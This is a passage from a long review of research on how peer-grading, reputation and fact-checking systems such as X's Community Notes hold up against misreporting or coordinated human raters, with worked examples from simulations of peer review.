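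They then applied it to reputation systems for online marketplaces, where no payoff formula is available. There are ten buyers for every seller, and buyers choose sellers by reputation and rate each purchase. Four published mechanisms are designed to make honest rating worthwhile. Two pay buyers according to how their ratings compare with other buyers' ratings, and one of these keeps the payments as low as possible. The "credibility" mechanism has both buyer and seller report on each sale, and temporarily suspends both if their reports disagree. The "trust-based" mechanism lets buyers choose other buyers as advisers, and sellers give better offers to popular advisers.

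| Attack | What the attackers do | Most robust mechanism | Least robust mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Rate at random | All four withstood any share | – |
| Constant | Report the opposite of their experience | Trust-based | Low-budget side payments |
| Whitewashing | Lie, then return under a new identity | Both side-payment mechanisms | Credibility |
| Collusive | Buy as a group from trusted sellers and rate them badly | Credibility | Trust-based |

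The ranking depends on the attack. Liars struggle to become advisers on their own, but a group of liars can appoint one another. Suspension deters a lying group, but not someone who can return under a new name. Side payments that compare a buyer with the majority fail once liars become the majority, so their robustness against the constant attack was about one half.

Perfect robustness against random ratings means only that honest rating kept giving buyers a higher payoff than random rating. If nine in ten ratings are random, reputations carry little information about the sellers, and this measure would not detect that. In each test, the adapting buyers could choose only between honesty and the attack under study. Liu and colleagues leave searching for the worst attack and combining several attacks to future work.

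Permanent misreporters and adapting ones can appear in the same class, and together they do more damage than either would alone. Suppose that, under output agreement in the two-state example, 20% of a class always says 1 out of laziness and the other 80% adapt. The tipping share is still 31% of the whole class, so it takes only about 13% of the adaptable students to start a drift to everyone saying 1.

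### What changes with the learning model

A basin can depend on how people learn as well as on the payment rule. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, show that in symmetric games with two strategies, the basins are the same under a wide range of learning rules. These include the replicator equation and best-response learning, in which people who reconsider switch to whatever currently earns most. But they also construct games with three strategies in which the basins under those two rules overlap by as little as one likes.

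Output agreement with three strategies shows a milder form of this. In the class with 48% honest graders, honesty earns the most at the start, so under best-response learning everyone who reconsiders becomes honest, and the whole class ends up honest. Under the replicator equation, the same class ends up always saying 1. The honest basin covers about 33% of starting mixes under best-response learning and about 21% under the replicator equation. A study that reports only one of these figures does not show how much its result depends on the learning rule it assumes.

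*Why Learning Doesnt Add Up* adds that a mixture of learning rules does not necessarily behave like their average. In one class of coordination games, a population reaches a different equilibrium if it has a small chance of using a second rule, such as copying whoever does best.

Another method, stochastic stability, gives a result that doesn't depend on the starting mix. Wellman and colleagues trace it to work by Young in 1993. Participants occasionally switch strategy by mistake, and the analyst asks where the population spends nearly all its time as mistakes become very rare. In the two-strategy essay example, it takes simultaneous mistakes by about 31% of the class to leave honesty and by about 69% to return, so in the very long run the class almost always says 1. The method therefore selects one equilibrium, but over a period far too long to matter to a teacher. If each of 100 students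 makes a mistake 1% of the time, the chance that 31 do so on the same assignment is below one in 10³⁵.

### A proof about learners

In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) prove results about learning, whereas the studies above simulate it. Two graders, Alice and Bob, see a new essay in each round and each report one of two grades. Each can report the signal honestly, invert it, always report 1 or always report 0.

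Their first result is that learners with "no regret" may never settle on honesty. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, it earns about as much as the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight. Many learning algorithms have this property. For any payment rule that looks back over a fixed number of rounds, there are two no-regret learners that commit to a sequence of uninformative reports as soon as they are given the rule. The sequence pays well enough that both still meet the no-regret condition.

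The second result is about learners who choose a strategy based only on how much each strategy would have earned so far. If they favour strategies with higher totals, and almost always use one that is far ahead, then under the bonus-and-penalty rule Alice and Bob converge with probability 1 to either both being honest or both inverting.

Constant reporting never builds up a lead, mainly because its bonuses and deductions cancel. In each round, the rule pays 1 if Alice's report matches Bob's current report, and deducts 1 if it matches his previous one. If she always says 1, the deduction in each round cancels the bonus from the round before, so her total always stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and inversion always add up to zero, so at any point at least one of them is zero or higher. If both graders favour honesty for a while, both earn more from it and favour it more strongly.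 If one is honest and the other inverts, both lose money until one changes.

The theorem in the 2022 version had a gap, which a revised version closes by adding a condition. As the leading strategy pulls ahead, the chance of trying an inferior one must shrink fast enough that learners eventually stop experimenting. Without this condition, the probability of using the winning strategy still tends to one, but a learner might never entirely stop experimenting. The revision also withdraws most of the support that the simulations gave the theorem. The code drew signals from a distribution that violates the theorem's assumptions, and it counted pairs that had agreed on an uninformative report as having converged.

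This theorem also counts it as success if both learners end up inverting their grades, because a rule that uses only reports cannot distinguish that outcome from both being honest without some information about which grade is more common. The rule treats the two outcomes alike, so inexperienced learners are about equally likely to reach either. Shnayder and colleagues found that the bonus-and-penalty rule always leads to honesty, but they had left inverters out. If inverters are allowed in the two-state example, the replicator equation leads to honesty only when honest graders outnumber inverters at the start, which is true of half of all possible mixes.

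### Weighting outcomes by how likely they are

Basins can also be part of the measure of output quality. Phelps, Parsons and McBurney, in *An evolutionary game-theoretic comparison of two double-auction market designs*, compared two designs for a market in which buyers and sellers both make offers. A clearing house collects all the offers before matching them, and a continuous auction matches each offer as it arrives. Traders could state truthfully what the goods were worth to them, use a learning rule designed to imitate human traders, or use an automated bidding strategy.

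They estimated payoffs from 2,000 simulated markets for each combination of strategies, then used the replicator equation to trace how 1,000 random starting mixes would change. With ten traders, the mix could settle on any one of the three strategies in both markets.

| Everyone ends up using | Clearing house: share of starts | Efficiency | Continuous auction: share of starts | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
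| Truth-telling | 38% | 1.00 | 5% | 0.86 |
| Human-like learning | 11% | 0.99 | 70% | 0.97 |
| Automated bidding | 51% | 0.99 | 25% | 0.94 |

Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieves. If all traders were honest, the continuous auction's efficiency would be 0.86, and it would look like a poor design. Weighting each outcome by the size of its basin of attraction gives 0.05 × 0.86 + 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.94 = 0.96, against 0.99 for the clearing house. Phelps and colleagues judge this small loss acceptable because the continuous auction handles a larger volume of trade.

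The same calculation gives output agreement a weighted accuracy of only about 59% in the two-state example. About 21% of starting mixes lead to honesty, where a panel of three graders gives the right verdict 93% of the time. The rest lead to a constant report, which is right half the time.

Both calculations assume that every starting mix is equally likely. This is their weakest step, because the observed starting point can matter more than the size of any basin. A class's mix in its first week is not random, and if 80% of its students begin honestly, they may stay honest under output agreement. Phelps and colleagues argue that if traders in a clearing house are observed to be truthful, an analyst predicting the effect of a switch to continuous trading should give more weight to starting mixes near truth-telling. In the extreme case where every start is inside the truth-telling basin, the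 forecast for the continuous auction drops from 0.96 to 0.86.

### Worst case or plausible case

The argument for testing only plausible mixes is that worst-case testing rejects good rules. Wellman and colleagues say that worst-case behaviour by other players is "not generally a realistic expectation" outside games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because expecting it ignores what those players want.

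Velez and Brown (2026), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, consider two people who each own a house and prefer the other's. Under the top trading cycles rule, each points to a house, and they swap if each points to the other's. Both pointing to their own house is an equilibrium, since neither can bring about a swap alone. A designer who requires every equilibrium to be good must therefore reject the rule. But pointing to the preferred house can never hurt. If people choose better options at least as often as worse ones, as laboratory data support, each owner will point to the other's house at least half the time. Each is then clearly better off pointing to the other's house, so their behaviour never comes close to the no-trade equilibrium. Velez and Brown extend the result to other rules that fail the requirement that every equilibrium be good, including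 median voting.

Their filter rules out some equilibria. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one bidder values the item at 3 and the other at 2, both know this, and bids must be 1, 2 or 3. The weaker bidder loses with a bid of 1 or 2, so has no reason not to choose between them at random, and the seller then gets 1.5 on average instead of 2. This equilibrium survives the filter. It disappears if the weaker bidder thinks the rival could have any value, because a low bid then risks losing a profitable purchase. Velez and Brown conclude that a mechanism's safety can depend on what information participants have, which an all-or-nothing test can't show.

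The main reasons for worst-case testing are that agents may coordinate or attack the mechanism. Every learning model in this section changes a population through small, separate steps, but agents who communicate can change their strategies together all at once. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) studies joint deviations by groups of limited size. One example is a peer prediction rule with 100 agents, 40 of whom agree to report the same signal whatever they see.

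Under output agreement, such a jump can move a class from honesty to everyone always saying 1. If 40 students in an honest class of 100 agree in a group chat to always say 1, each expects to earn 0.727 instead of 0.75, a small initial loss. But a member who goes back to honesty alone would earn only 0.671, so nobody leaves. The 60 honest students would now earn more by joining, and if they all do, everyone earns 1. No student acting alone would have started this in an honest class, and the replicator equation rules it out from there. An attacker who wants to damage the output and doesn't mind losing money can start the same process.

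A researcher also cannot use one list of plausible mixes for every payment rule, because whether a class would drift toward giving everyone a 10 depends on whether the rule rewards that strategy. Under output agreement, a class in which everyone gives 10s is a stable end point, and a learning model will reach it from any starting mix with enough such students. Under a rule that never rewards the strategy, students in the same class would abandon it after a few assignments. A designer who dismisses the mix as implausible before running the learning model may therefore exclude the outcome that the rule produces.

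For a course, the choice depends mostly on who could push the class past a tipping share. If students grade anonymously, cannot easily confer and begin mostly honest, a failure that needs 70 simultaneous misreporters is a weak reason to reject a rule, and the basin around the likely starting mix is the better guide. If they share a group chat, the tipping share is the relevant number, because 31 students can push the class past it in an evening. A marketplace where a seller can hire fake buyers needs the same caution, and there the misreporters will not learn to become honest again.

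## A test of a deployed system: Community Notes

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which ones every user sees. Raters are unpaid, and those who misreport do so to make a note appear or keep it hidden, so the useful measure here is how much the quality of the algorithm's output falls. X publishes the algorithm's code and the ratings, so researchers can run the real algorithm on simulated raters.

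### How X chooses which notes to publish

The pilot version published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, which left it open to organised groups. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title, replaced the vote count with a model that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

A rating is 1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful and 0 for Not Helpful. The constant μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the friendliness of rater u, and i_n is the helpfulness of note n. The last two terms place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from who agrees with whom. In practice the scale mostly follows political orientation.

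The algorithm picks the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the model attributes ratings to shared viewpoint where it can and counts only the remainder as helpfulness. X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

Suppose the penalties are about the size X now uses, and a note gets twenty Helpful ratings, each 0.8 above the model's prediction for that rater before accounting for viewpoint. If ten raters are at +0.5 on the viewpoint scale and ten are at −0.5, i_n is 0.55 and X can publish the note. If all twenty are at +0.5, i_n is only 0.30 and f_n is 0.74, so the note fails both tests.

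A filter then removes unreliable raters. The algorithm fits the model once, gives each note a provisional label (Helpful, Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings), and checks how often each rater agreed with the labels. It drops anyone below 66% and fits the model again without them. In Wojcik and colleagues' data, this step and a similar one for note writers removed about half of the raters. According to X's documentation, *Contributor helpfulness scores*, the filter counts only ratings made in a note's first 48 hours and before it had a status, so a rater can't build a good record by copying known results. It also ignores notes that end up as Needs More Ratings.

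### Simulating bad raters

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (November 2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues tested this algorithm on simulated raters whose intentions they knew.

1. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.5. Each of 10,750 raters got a friendliness, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.2, and notes and raters both got a viewpoint.
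2. They linked raters to notes at random, while keeping the number of ratings per note and per rater close to the real data. This made about 1.84 million ratings, or 92 per note.
3. For each link, they added up the four terms of X's own model, using the true values. If the total is 0.5, the three ratings are equally likely. If it is 0.6, the rater chooses Helpful 95% of the time.
4. They ran the algorithm on the ratings and compared its decisions with those that the true values would justify.

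A bad rater follows the same rule as an honest one for notes with true helpfulness below 0.4. For notes at or above 0.4, the bad rater swaps the probabilities of Helpful and Not Helpful. The study varies the share of bad raters and how often they do this.

It measures two main errors. The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that the algorithm doesn't publish, and the pollution rate is the share of published notes that are truly unhelpful. Both reach 100% when about 12% of raters are bad and always misbehave, or when more than 20% are bad and misbehave about 70% of the time. These thresholds are approximate because they come from one simulated dataset for each combination of bad-rater share and misbehavior rate.

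The pollution rate reached 100% because the algorithm stopped publishing helpful notes, while the number of unhelpful notes on display barely changed. Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes are helpful, and the algorithm publishes 180 of them along with 60 unhelpful ones. Suppression is then 40% and pollution is 25%. If the algorithm instead publishes only the 60 unhelpful notes, both rates are 100%.

The algorithm also made many errors when everyone was honest. Truong and colleagues found suppression and pollution of 30% to 40% in their baseline. The published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved publication, so most of these mistakes involved notes close to the publication threshold. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, suppression was 1.3% and pollution 7%. Much of the baseline error therefore comes from having few ratings per note.

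### Whether the attackers coordinate

The raters in the 12% result do not coordinate. Each one marks down every helpful note, whatever its politics, so Truong and colleagues call them "indiscriminate".

A separate experiment simulates "coordinated" bad raters, who mark down only the helpful notes on one side of the viewpoint scale. They share a target but don't communicate or time their ratings. Averaged over 100 datasets, the algorithm broke down when about 20% of raters were bad. It then suppressed every helpful note on the targeted side, while its treatment of the other side hardly changed. The share of targeted notes it published fell from about 20% to about 1%.

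Polarisation lowers the threshold. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% coordinated bad raters, depending on how divided the raters were and whether they preferred to rate their own side's notes. The paper's abstract gives a range of 5–20%, which later work has repeated as a finding about a coordinated minority. That fairly describes the second experiment, but the 12% figure comes from the first.

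### Why the failure is sudden

Truong and colleagues attribute the sudden collapse to the failure of the rater filter, which judges raters against the consensus. The filter removed nearly all the bad raters while they were few, but stopped working once they reached about 12%, enough to shift that consensus.

The filter's rules suggest how this could happen. Suppose a bad rater has rated 40 notes that the first round labels Helpful and 60 that it labels Not Helpful. Only the ratings on the 60 bad notes match, so the rater scores 60%, below the 66% threshold, and is filtered out. With more bad raters, some of the good notes change to Needs More Ratings, a status the filter ignores. If 20 of the 40 change, the same rater matches on 60 out of 80, or 75%, and stays. All the bad raters behave alike, so their scores pass 66% at about the same time.

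But the filter's failure can't be the main cause of the collapse and probably only accompanies it. When Truong and colleagues switched the filter off, the error rates were much the same and the breakdown came at about the same point.

The rating rule is another possible explanation. Honest raters in this simulation mark almost any clearly good note as Helpful, so notes with a true helpfulness of 0.7 and 1.2 receive nearly identical ratings and should get similar scores. Bad raters lower all of these scores by a similar amount, so a small increase in the share of bad raters can push many notes below 0.40.

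The rule also gives bad raters an unrealistic skill, because they know exactly which notes are above 0.4. When 12% of raters are bad, a note with no political slant and a true helpfulness of 0.39 gets about 93% Helpful ratings, since bad raters treat it honestly. A similar note at 0.41 gets about 83%, and even a perfect one gets at most 88%. Notes just below the line therefore get better ratings than any note that deserves publication, which helps explain why pollution reaches 100% along with suppression. Real saboteurs would misjudge some notes near the line, which would make the two groups of notes harder to tell apart.

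### Could this happen on X?

Truong and colleagues' data contained 1,153,498 raters, so 12% would be about 138,000 people. All of them would have to recognise good notes on both sides of politics and vote against them, while rating bad notes honestly. Such a campaign would suit somebody who wanted to discredit the whole system, but it is hard to see how they would find so many raters.

The evidence for targeted campaigns is better. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by a journalism research centre at Columbia University, describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's own X posts as not helpful. The note had gone public about three hours after its author proposed it, and it lost its Helpful status about 24 hours later. Other people were rating the note too, so the investigation can't show that the subscribers caused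 the change. It found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another.

The study's thresholds are hard to apply to these campaigns. The simulation scatters bad raters across notes at random, so with 12% bad raters a typical note gets about 11 bad ratings out of 92. People on a Telegram channel can all rate the same note, so a tiny share of X's raters could supply a large share of that note's ratings. On the other hand, the study picks its bad raters at random, apparently regardless of their politics. A partisan channel's followers would mostly be on one side of the scale, and the model might treat some of their opposition as a difference in viewpoint.

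Raters also differ greatly in how much they rate. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran X's production code without a tiny number of the most active raters and found that notes changed status. If bad raters were unusually active, far fewer than 12% might be enough.

Truong and colleagues matched three things to real data: the mix of ratings (59.6% Helpful, 37.4% Not Helpful and 3.0% in between), the number of ratings per note and per rater, and the value of μ. They drew ten million combinations of settings and kept those that reproduced the mix of ratings. This constrained average helpfulness fairly well but barely constrained the spread of viewpoints and friendliness, and the study's results are sensitive to both. They did not use data to set the behaviour of the bad raters.

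They used the code that X released on 27 June 2025, and counted a note as published if it passed the two thresholds on i_n and f_n. The result therefore applies to the core model, and doesn't show which notes X's full system, with its other checks, would have displayed.

### What has changed since

X had several of those other checks, and has added more. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a joint study by Stanford and X's Community Notes team, found that coordinated accounts could make it look as if opposing camps agreed on a note. The study lists these safeguards:

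- One check looks for accounts that rate together suspiciously often, and can discard their ratings.
- Another recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note that then scores too low must collect more ratings.
- A note needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.
- The newest check, which X deployed because of this work, recalculates a note's score from ratings that X itself asked contributors to give. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note.

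Most of these can only stop a note from appearing. They would do little to help a good note that bad raters had already pushed below 0.40, which is the failure Truong and colleagues simulated. Discarding suspicious ratings could help if the attackers' rating pattern stands out.

In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose changing the model itself. After adjusting for viewpoint, the standard model gives every rater equal influence on a note's helpfulness. Their version multiplies i_n by a number for each rater that is larger if the rater's past ratings have followed the estimated quality of notes. On real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, it matched the standard model's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. Artificial attacks that the researchers added to these data changed its scores much less than the standard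 model's. But the model still learns the raters' numbers from the ratings themselves, so a large enough group of bad raters could presumably distort them too.

### A publication rule with axioms

In *Needs More Ratings* (November 2026), Laprevotte instead states the properties that a publication rule should have, designs a rule around them and proves that the rule has them.

One target is an oddity in X's current score, which a Helpful rating can lower enough for a note to lose its place. The penalty on i_n has the same effect as adding about nine neutral ratings to every note, which pulls its score toward zero. If a note has 50 ratings from a balanced set of viewpoints, and these ratings total 23.7 more than their raters usually give, its score is 23.7/(50 + 8.97) = 0.402, so X can publish it. If a generous rater, whose ratings average 0.8, then marks it Helpful, the total rises by only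 0.2 and the score falls to 23.9/59.97 = 0.399, which is too low for X to publish the note.

Laprevotte's rule keeps X's estimates of the raters but replaces the score. It describes each note by eight numbers, four for each side of the viewpoint scale: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people near the far end. One note beats another if it has at least as much of everything on both sides, and no more opposition. The rule publishes a note under four conditions:

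1. It beats at least five notes that X has published before.
2. No note that X has rated Not Helpful beats it.
3. Its total support is above a minimum, equal to about eight typical ratings.
4. All of this remains true after one more hostile rating of the greatest possible weight, on either side.

The rule therefore guarantees that if it publishes a note, it also publishes any note with evidence at least as strong on all eight numbers. It also guarantees that a supportive rating never causes a published note to be withdrawn, and that a published note still meets the first three conditions after any single hostile rating.

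These guarantees hold for every possible pattern of ratings, but only if the estimates of the raters and the list of past decisions stay fixed, people add ratings but never change them, and nobody manipulates X's other checks. Truong and colleagues' attack falls outside these limits because it puts about 11 bad ratings on a typical note, when the guarantee covers one, and the bad raters also affect the estimates of the other raters.

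The guarantees also do not cover whether a note is accurate. The rule treats X's past decisions as the standard, so if attackers had got a weak note published, it would count as a precedent for others.

Evidence on quality has to come from data, so Laprevotte replayed 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published, and another 35,945 that X hadn't. Among the ratings contributors gave at X's request, 85.8% of those on the additional notes were Helpful, compared with 86.5% of those on notes that only X published. Protecting against two hostile ratings instead of one would have cut the additional notes to 8,588 and made the rule slower than X.

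### Attacking the new rule

Laprevotte also simulated attacks in which a few accounts each add one rating to a single note, to suppress it if it is published or promote it if it is pending. The table shows the share of 10,000 target notes that the accounts could flip if X's algorithm already had estimates of the accounts' friendliness and viewpoint. In the second column of results, a note appears if either X's core model or the new rule would publish it.

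| Attack | Accounts | Core model alone | Core model or new rule | With promotion margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress | 1 | 24.4% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Suppress | 5 | 66.4% | 52.5% | 55.9% |
| Suppress | 10 | 82.9% | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| Promote | 1 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Promote | 5 | 4.0% | 17.7% | 11.9% |
| Promote | 10 | 18.3% | 48.0% | 43.5% |

The core model here is a reconstruction that agrees only moderately with X's real decisions, and no other users respond to the attack in the simulation. On X, a newly published note attracts more ratings, which could undo some of the damage. Even so, the table shows that a tipping share of 12% of all raters is a poor guide to the safety of a single note, because many published notes are so close to the threshold that one hostile rating is enough to remove them.

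The new rule helps most where its guarantee applies. Against one hostile account, it cuts suppression by more than three-quarters, and the remaining 5.6% includes notes that only the core model had published. Against ten accounts, it makes little difference. In the simulation, the new rule also lets five accounts promote more than four times as many pending notes as before, a drawback that the guarantees don't cover.

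Laprevotte's remedy, the promotion margin, adds another provable property. Under it, the system publishes a note only if the note would still qualify after losing its strongest possible supportive rating on either side. A single account can no longer get a note past the new rule by supporting it, and in the simulation the account's success rate falls back to that under the core model. The margin also reduces the number of extra notes from 35,945 to 19,927 and the typical gain in speed from 0.9 hours to 0.17. Five accounts can still promote 11.9% of the pending notes, three times as many as under the core model alone.

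## Checking that the result does not depend on the model

The 12% breakdown in the Community Notes simulation came from one program, with one formula for generating ratings and one kind of saboteur. A coding mistake, an arbitrary setting or a doubtful assumption could each produce a figure like that. The easiest check is to run the code on a case with a known answer. A researcher can then vary the settings, and finally replace an assumption to see which conclusions still hold.

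### Reproducing a known answer

The two-state essay example is a good first test for a peer grading simulator because its answers follow from a few lines of algebra. Under output agreement, a grader in an honest class earns 0.75, and the tipping share for "always say 1" is 31%. Suppose the program simulates 10,000 essays at a given share of misreporters and computes, for each essay, how much more a grader would earn by saying 1 than by being honest. Near the tipping share, this gain has a standard deviation of about 0.67, so its average has a standard error of 0.0067. The average gain rises by 0.0065 for each extra percentage point of misreporters, so the simulated tipping share should be within about two points of 31%, and a result of 25% almost certainly means a bug.

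One easy mistake is to draw each grader's signal separately, without first deciding whether the essay is good. Honest graders then match each other only 50.5% of the time, while a grader who always says 1 matches an honest peer 55% of the time, so the program outputs a tipping share of zero.

This test misses other mistakes. If the program sometimes pairs a grader with themselves, both strategies gain the same amount and the tipping share stays at 31%. The error does change the payments, most clearly in a tiny class, where three honest graders would earn 0.83 each instead of 0.75. It therefore helps to compare every payment in a small class with the exact table, as well as the tipping share.

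*Social preferences in the public goods game* applies the same idea to a game in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. It starts with agents who care only about their own payoff, and compares the results with the predictions of game theory under no, mild and severe punishment. A mismatch may not be a bug, because these agents learn by trial and error, and an agent that tries its best option while the others happen to contribute very little will undervalue that option. Running the known case with fixed strategies first, and then switching on learning, separates bugs from the effects of learning.

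Comparing a simulation's output with a known answer tests only the code that the comparison runs. The two-state example, for instance, does not run an estimator of graders' biases, so the estimator needs a separate test on reports to which the researcher has added biases.

### Varying the settings, one at a time and together

Most studies vary one setting at a time and hold the others at their usual values. *Evaluating alternative systems of peer review* does this for a "cascade" system, in which journals pass rejected papers to others in the same group. Counting the usual values, it tries four numbers of journal groups, three rules for requesting new reviews and four probabilities that authors agree to the transfer. This takes nine configurations, whereas covering every combination would take 48. Any interaction between settings would appear only in the other 39, which change two or more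 settings at once.

*Is Three Better Than One?* (Bianchi and Squazzoni 2015) shows how large such an interaction can be. It simulates 240 scientists who take turns writing papers and refereeing them. In each round, journals publish the 30 submissions with the best average scores. Publishing brings a scientist more resources, which lead to better papers, but refereeing uses resources up. Fair referees score a paper close to its true quality. Unreliable referees spend half the effort and give a score far too low or far too high. In a third scenario, scientists referee fairly if their own last paper was accepted and retaliate with biased scores if it was rejected. The table gives the percentage of published papers that a perfect selection would have rejected.

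| Referees' behaviour | One referee | Two referees | Three referees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 5.6 | 9.9 | 13.4 |
| 25% chance of being unreliable | 15.3 | 13.0 | 14.9 |
| 33% chance | 21.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 50% chance | 29.0 | 15.9 | 12.9 |
| Rejected authors retaliate | 43.3 | 35.2 | 25.7 |

With three referees who are each unreliable half the time, the simulation gives 12.9% error, the lowest figure in its row. Varying the two settings separately would suggest 36.8%. Going from one fair referee to three adds 7.8 points of error, and making the single referee unreliable half the time adds 23.4.

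It would be useful to report the shares of unreliable reviews at which the ranking changes. Linear interpolation between the rows suggests that one referee is best until about 16% of reviews are unreliable, two are best from there to about 37%, and three are best beyond that. An editor who guesses that the share is between 20% and 35% can then use two referees without knowing it exactly.

The top row is odd, since averaging three independent fair opinions should reduce error. Bianchi and Squazzoni attribute it to random noise in judgment. A likelier cause is the resources that refereeing takes up. With three fair referees, scientists use about 1.45 units of resources on reviewing for every unit they put into submissions, against 0.36 with one, and this could change how much papers differ in quality. If so, the flip at 16% would disappear in a model where refereeing didn't affect anyone's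 research, and varying the reliability setting would not reveal this.

A full grid becomes impractical with many settings. Six settings with three values each make 729 combinations. Drawing combinations at random from the plausible ranges takes fewer runs and still covers interactions between settings. If the ranking flips in 5% of the space, 100 random draws have only a 0.6% chance of missing the flip. Varying the same six settings one at a time takes 13 configurations but could miss it every time.

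### Replacing an assumption: referees who block better work

Varying a model's settings does not change its rules. *Peer-review in a world with rational scientists* (Thurner and Hanel, 2010) is the clearest example of what can happen when the rules change.

They simulated 1,000 scientists for 500 rounds. Each scientist has an average quality drawn from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and each paper varies around its author's average with a standard deviation of 5. Two randomly chosen referees each accept or reject a paper. If they disagree, a coin toss decides. There are three types of referee:

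- Correct referees accept a paper if it is at least as good as the average of recently accepted papers.
- Selfish referees (Thurner and Hanel call them "rational") reject any paper better than their own average. They accept anything between a quality of 90 and that average.
- Random referees toss a coin.

With only correct referees, the average accepted paper scored above 120, about two standard deviations above the average submission. With 10% selfish referees, the average fell by about 10 points. Adding 10% random referees lowered it by roughly the same amount. Above 70% selfish referees, accepted papers were no better than submitted ones. Thurner and Hanel warn that peer review does no better than chance unless the selfish and random shares stay well below 30%, but in the case they give for this, about a third of the referees are selfish and another third are random.

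A short calculation explains the 10-point drop. With two referees and a coin toss for ties, a paper's chance of acceptance equals the chance that one randomly chosen referee would accept it. If 10% of referees are selfish, a paper of quality 95 gets in about 7% of the time, because correct referees reject it but 69% of selfish ones have an average above 95 and accept it. An excellent paper of quality 120 is about 10% less likely to be accepted, because nearly every selfish referee rejects it. Losing a tenth of the excellent papers hardly changes the average quality of the accepted papers, but mediocre papers are so much more common that letting in a few percent of them lowers it a lot. By this calculation, the correct referees' standard settles at about 114, and roughly a quarter of the papers accepted at that point are ones that correct referees would have rejected.

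The damage therefore comes mostly from the low minimum quality, 90, that selfish referees apply, which has little to do with selfishness. D'Andrea and O'Dwyer (2017) tested this in *Can editors save peer review from peer reviewers?* by rebuilding the model with two kinds of selfish referee, both of which reject work better than their own. "Indifferent" referees otherwise accept anything above 90, while "conscientious" ones apply the same minimum as impartial referees, 114.3, which only the best 10% of submissions reach. As the share of indifferent referees rose to 90%, the quality of the average published paper fell from near the top of the submitted range to the middle. With conscientious referees, it fell very little or not at all. The results were similar with three referees per paper and with lognormal instead of normal quality.

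They also changed the standard used by correct referees, which in the original model keeps rising until almost nothing gets published. With a fixed standard, the all-impartial community published papers at the 95th percentile on average instead of near the very top, so part of the original drop came from an unrealistically high starting point.

The good average result for conscientious referees does not show how many good papers they reject. Only about 8% of scientists in the model have an average above 114.3, so more than nine in ten conscientious selfish referees reject every paper they see. If half of all referees are conscientious and selfish, about half of the papers that deserve publication are rejected. D’Andrea and O’Dwyer make the general point that selfishness matters more if the aim is to publish excellent papers than if it is to raise the average.

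Mario Paolucci and Francisco Grimaldo changed how referees judge papers as well as what motivates them. In an earlier paper, *A simulation of disagreement for control of rational cheating in peer review*, Grimaldo and Paolucci (2012) had noted that Thurner and Hanel's referees can only accept or reject, and that the outcome is random when they disagree. In their own model, referees score papers from 1 to N. A referee sees a paper's true value with a probability equal to their skill, and otherwise sees a random value. Cheaters give a 1 to any paper they judge to be at least as good as their own usual work, and score the rest honestly. Conferences decide on the average score, and can drop committee members who disagree too often with the others.

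Suppose, for illustration, that three referees score papers out of 10, the conference accepts averages of 6 or more, and one referee is a cheater whose own papers usually deserve a 7. A paper worth 9 gets 9, 9 and 1, an average of 6.3, and is accepted. A paper worth 4 gets three 4s and is rejected. Blocking the strong paper takes at least two cheaters on the same panel, which happens 2.8% of the time when 10% of referees cheat. Under Thurner and Hanel's rules, one cheater out of two referees could send both papers to a coin toss.

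Paolucci and Grimaldo used this kind of replacement in *Mechanism change in a simulation of peer review* (2014). Their method, which they call redesign, is to replicate a published simulation with different mechanisms. They reproduced the high sensitivity to cheating found in earlier models, but this result was fragile to small changes in the rules. A digest by EASE, an association of science editors, summarizes the result as "a graceful decline in total quality" even with a substantial number of cheaters. Paolucci and Grimaldo conclude that researchers must explore a model's mechanisms as well as its parameters to support a theoretical claim. The code is public as *PR-M* in CoMSES, an online library of computational models, so anyone can test other rules.

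In the rebuilt models, cheaters still lowered the quality of published work, at least where they could let weak papers through, but a small share of them was no longer ruinous. This doesn't mean the models that predict less damage are right. Whether selfish referees let mediocre papers through depends on how real referees behave, and Bianchi and Squazzoni complain that journals and funding agencies provide too little data to estimate this.

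Thurner and Hanel also found, surprisingly, that a journal can lower its quality by demanding higher standards. This result rests on a similar assumption, that only the correct referees comply with the demand. These referees accept fewer papers while selfish referees go on accepting mediocre ones, so mediocre papers become a larger share of what the journal publishes.

### Adequate for which purpose?

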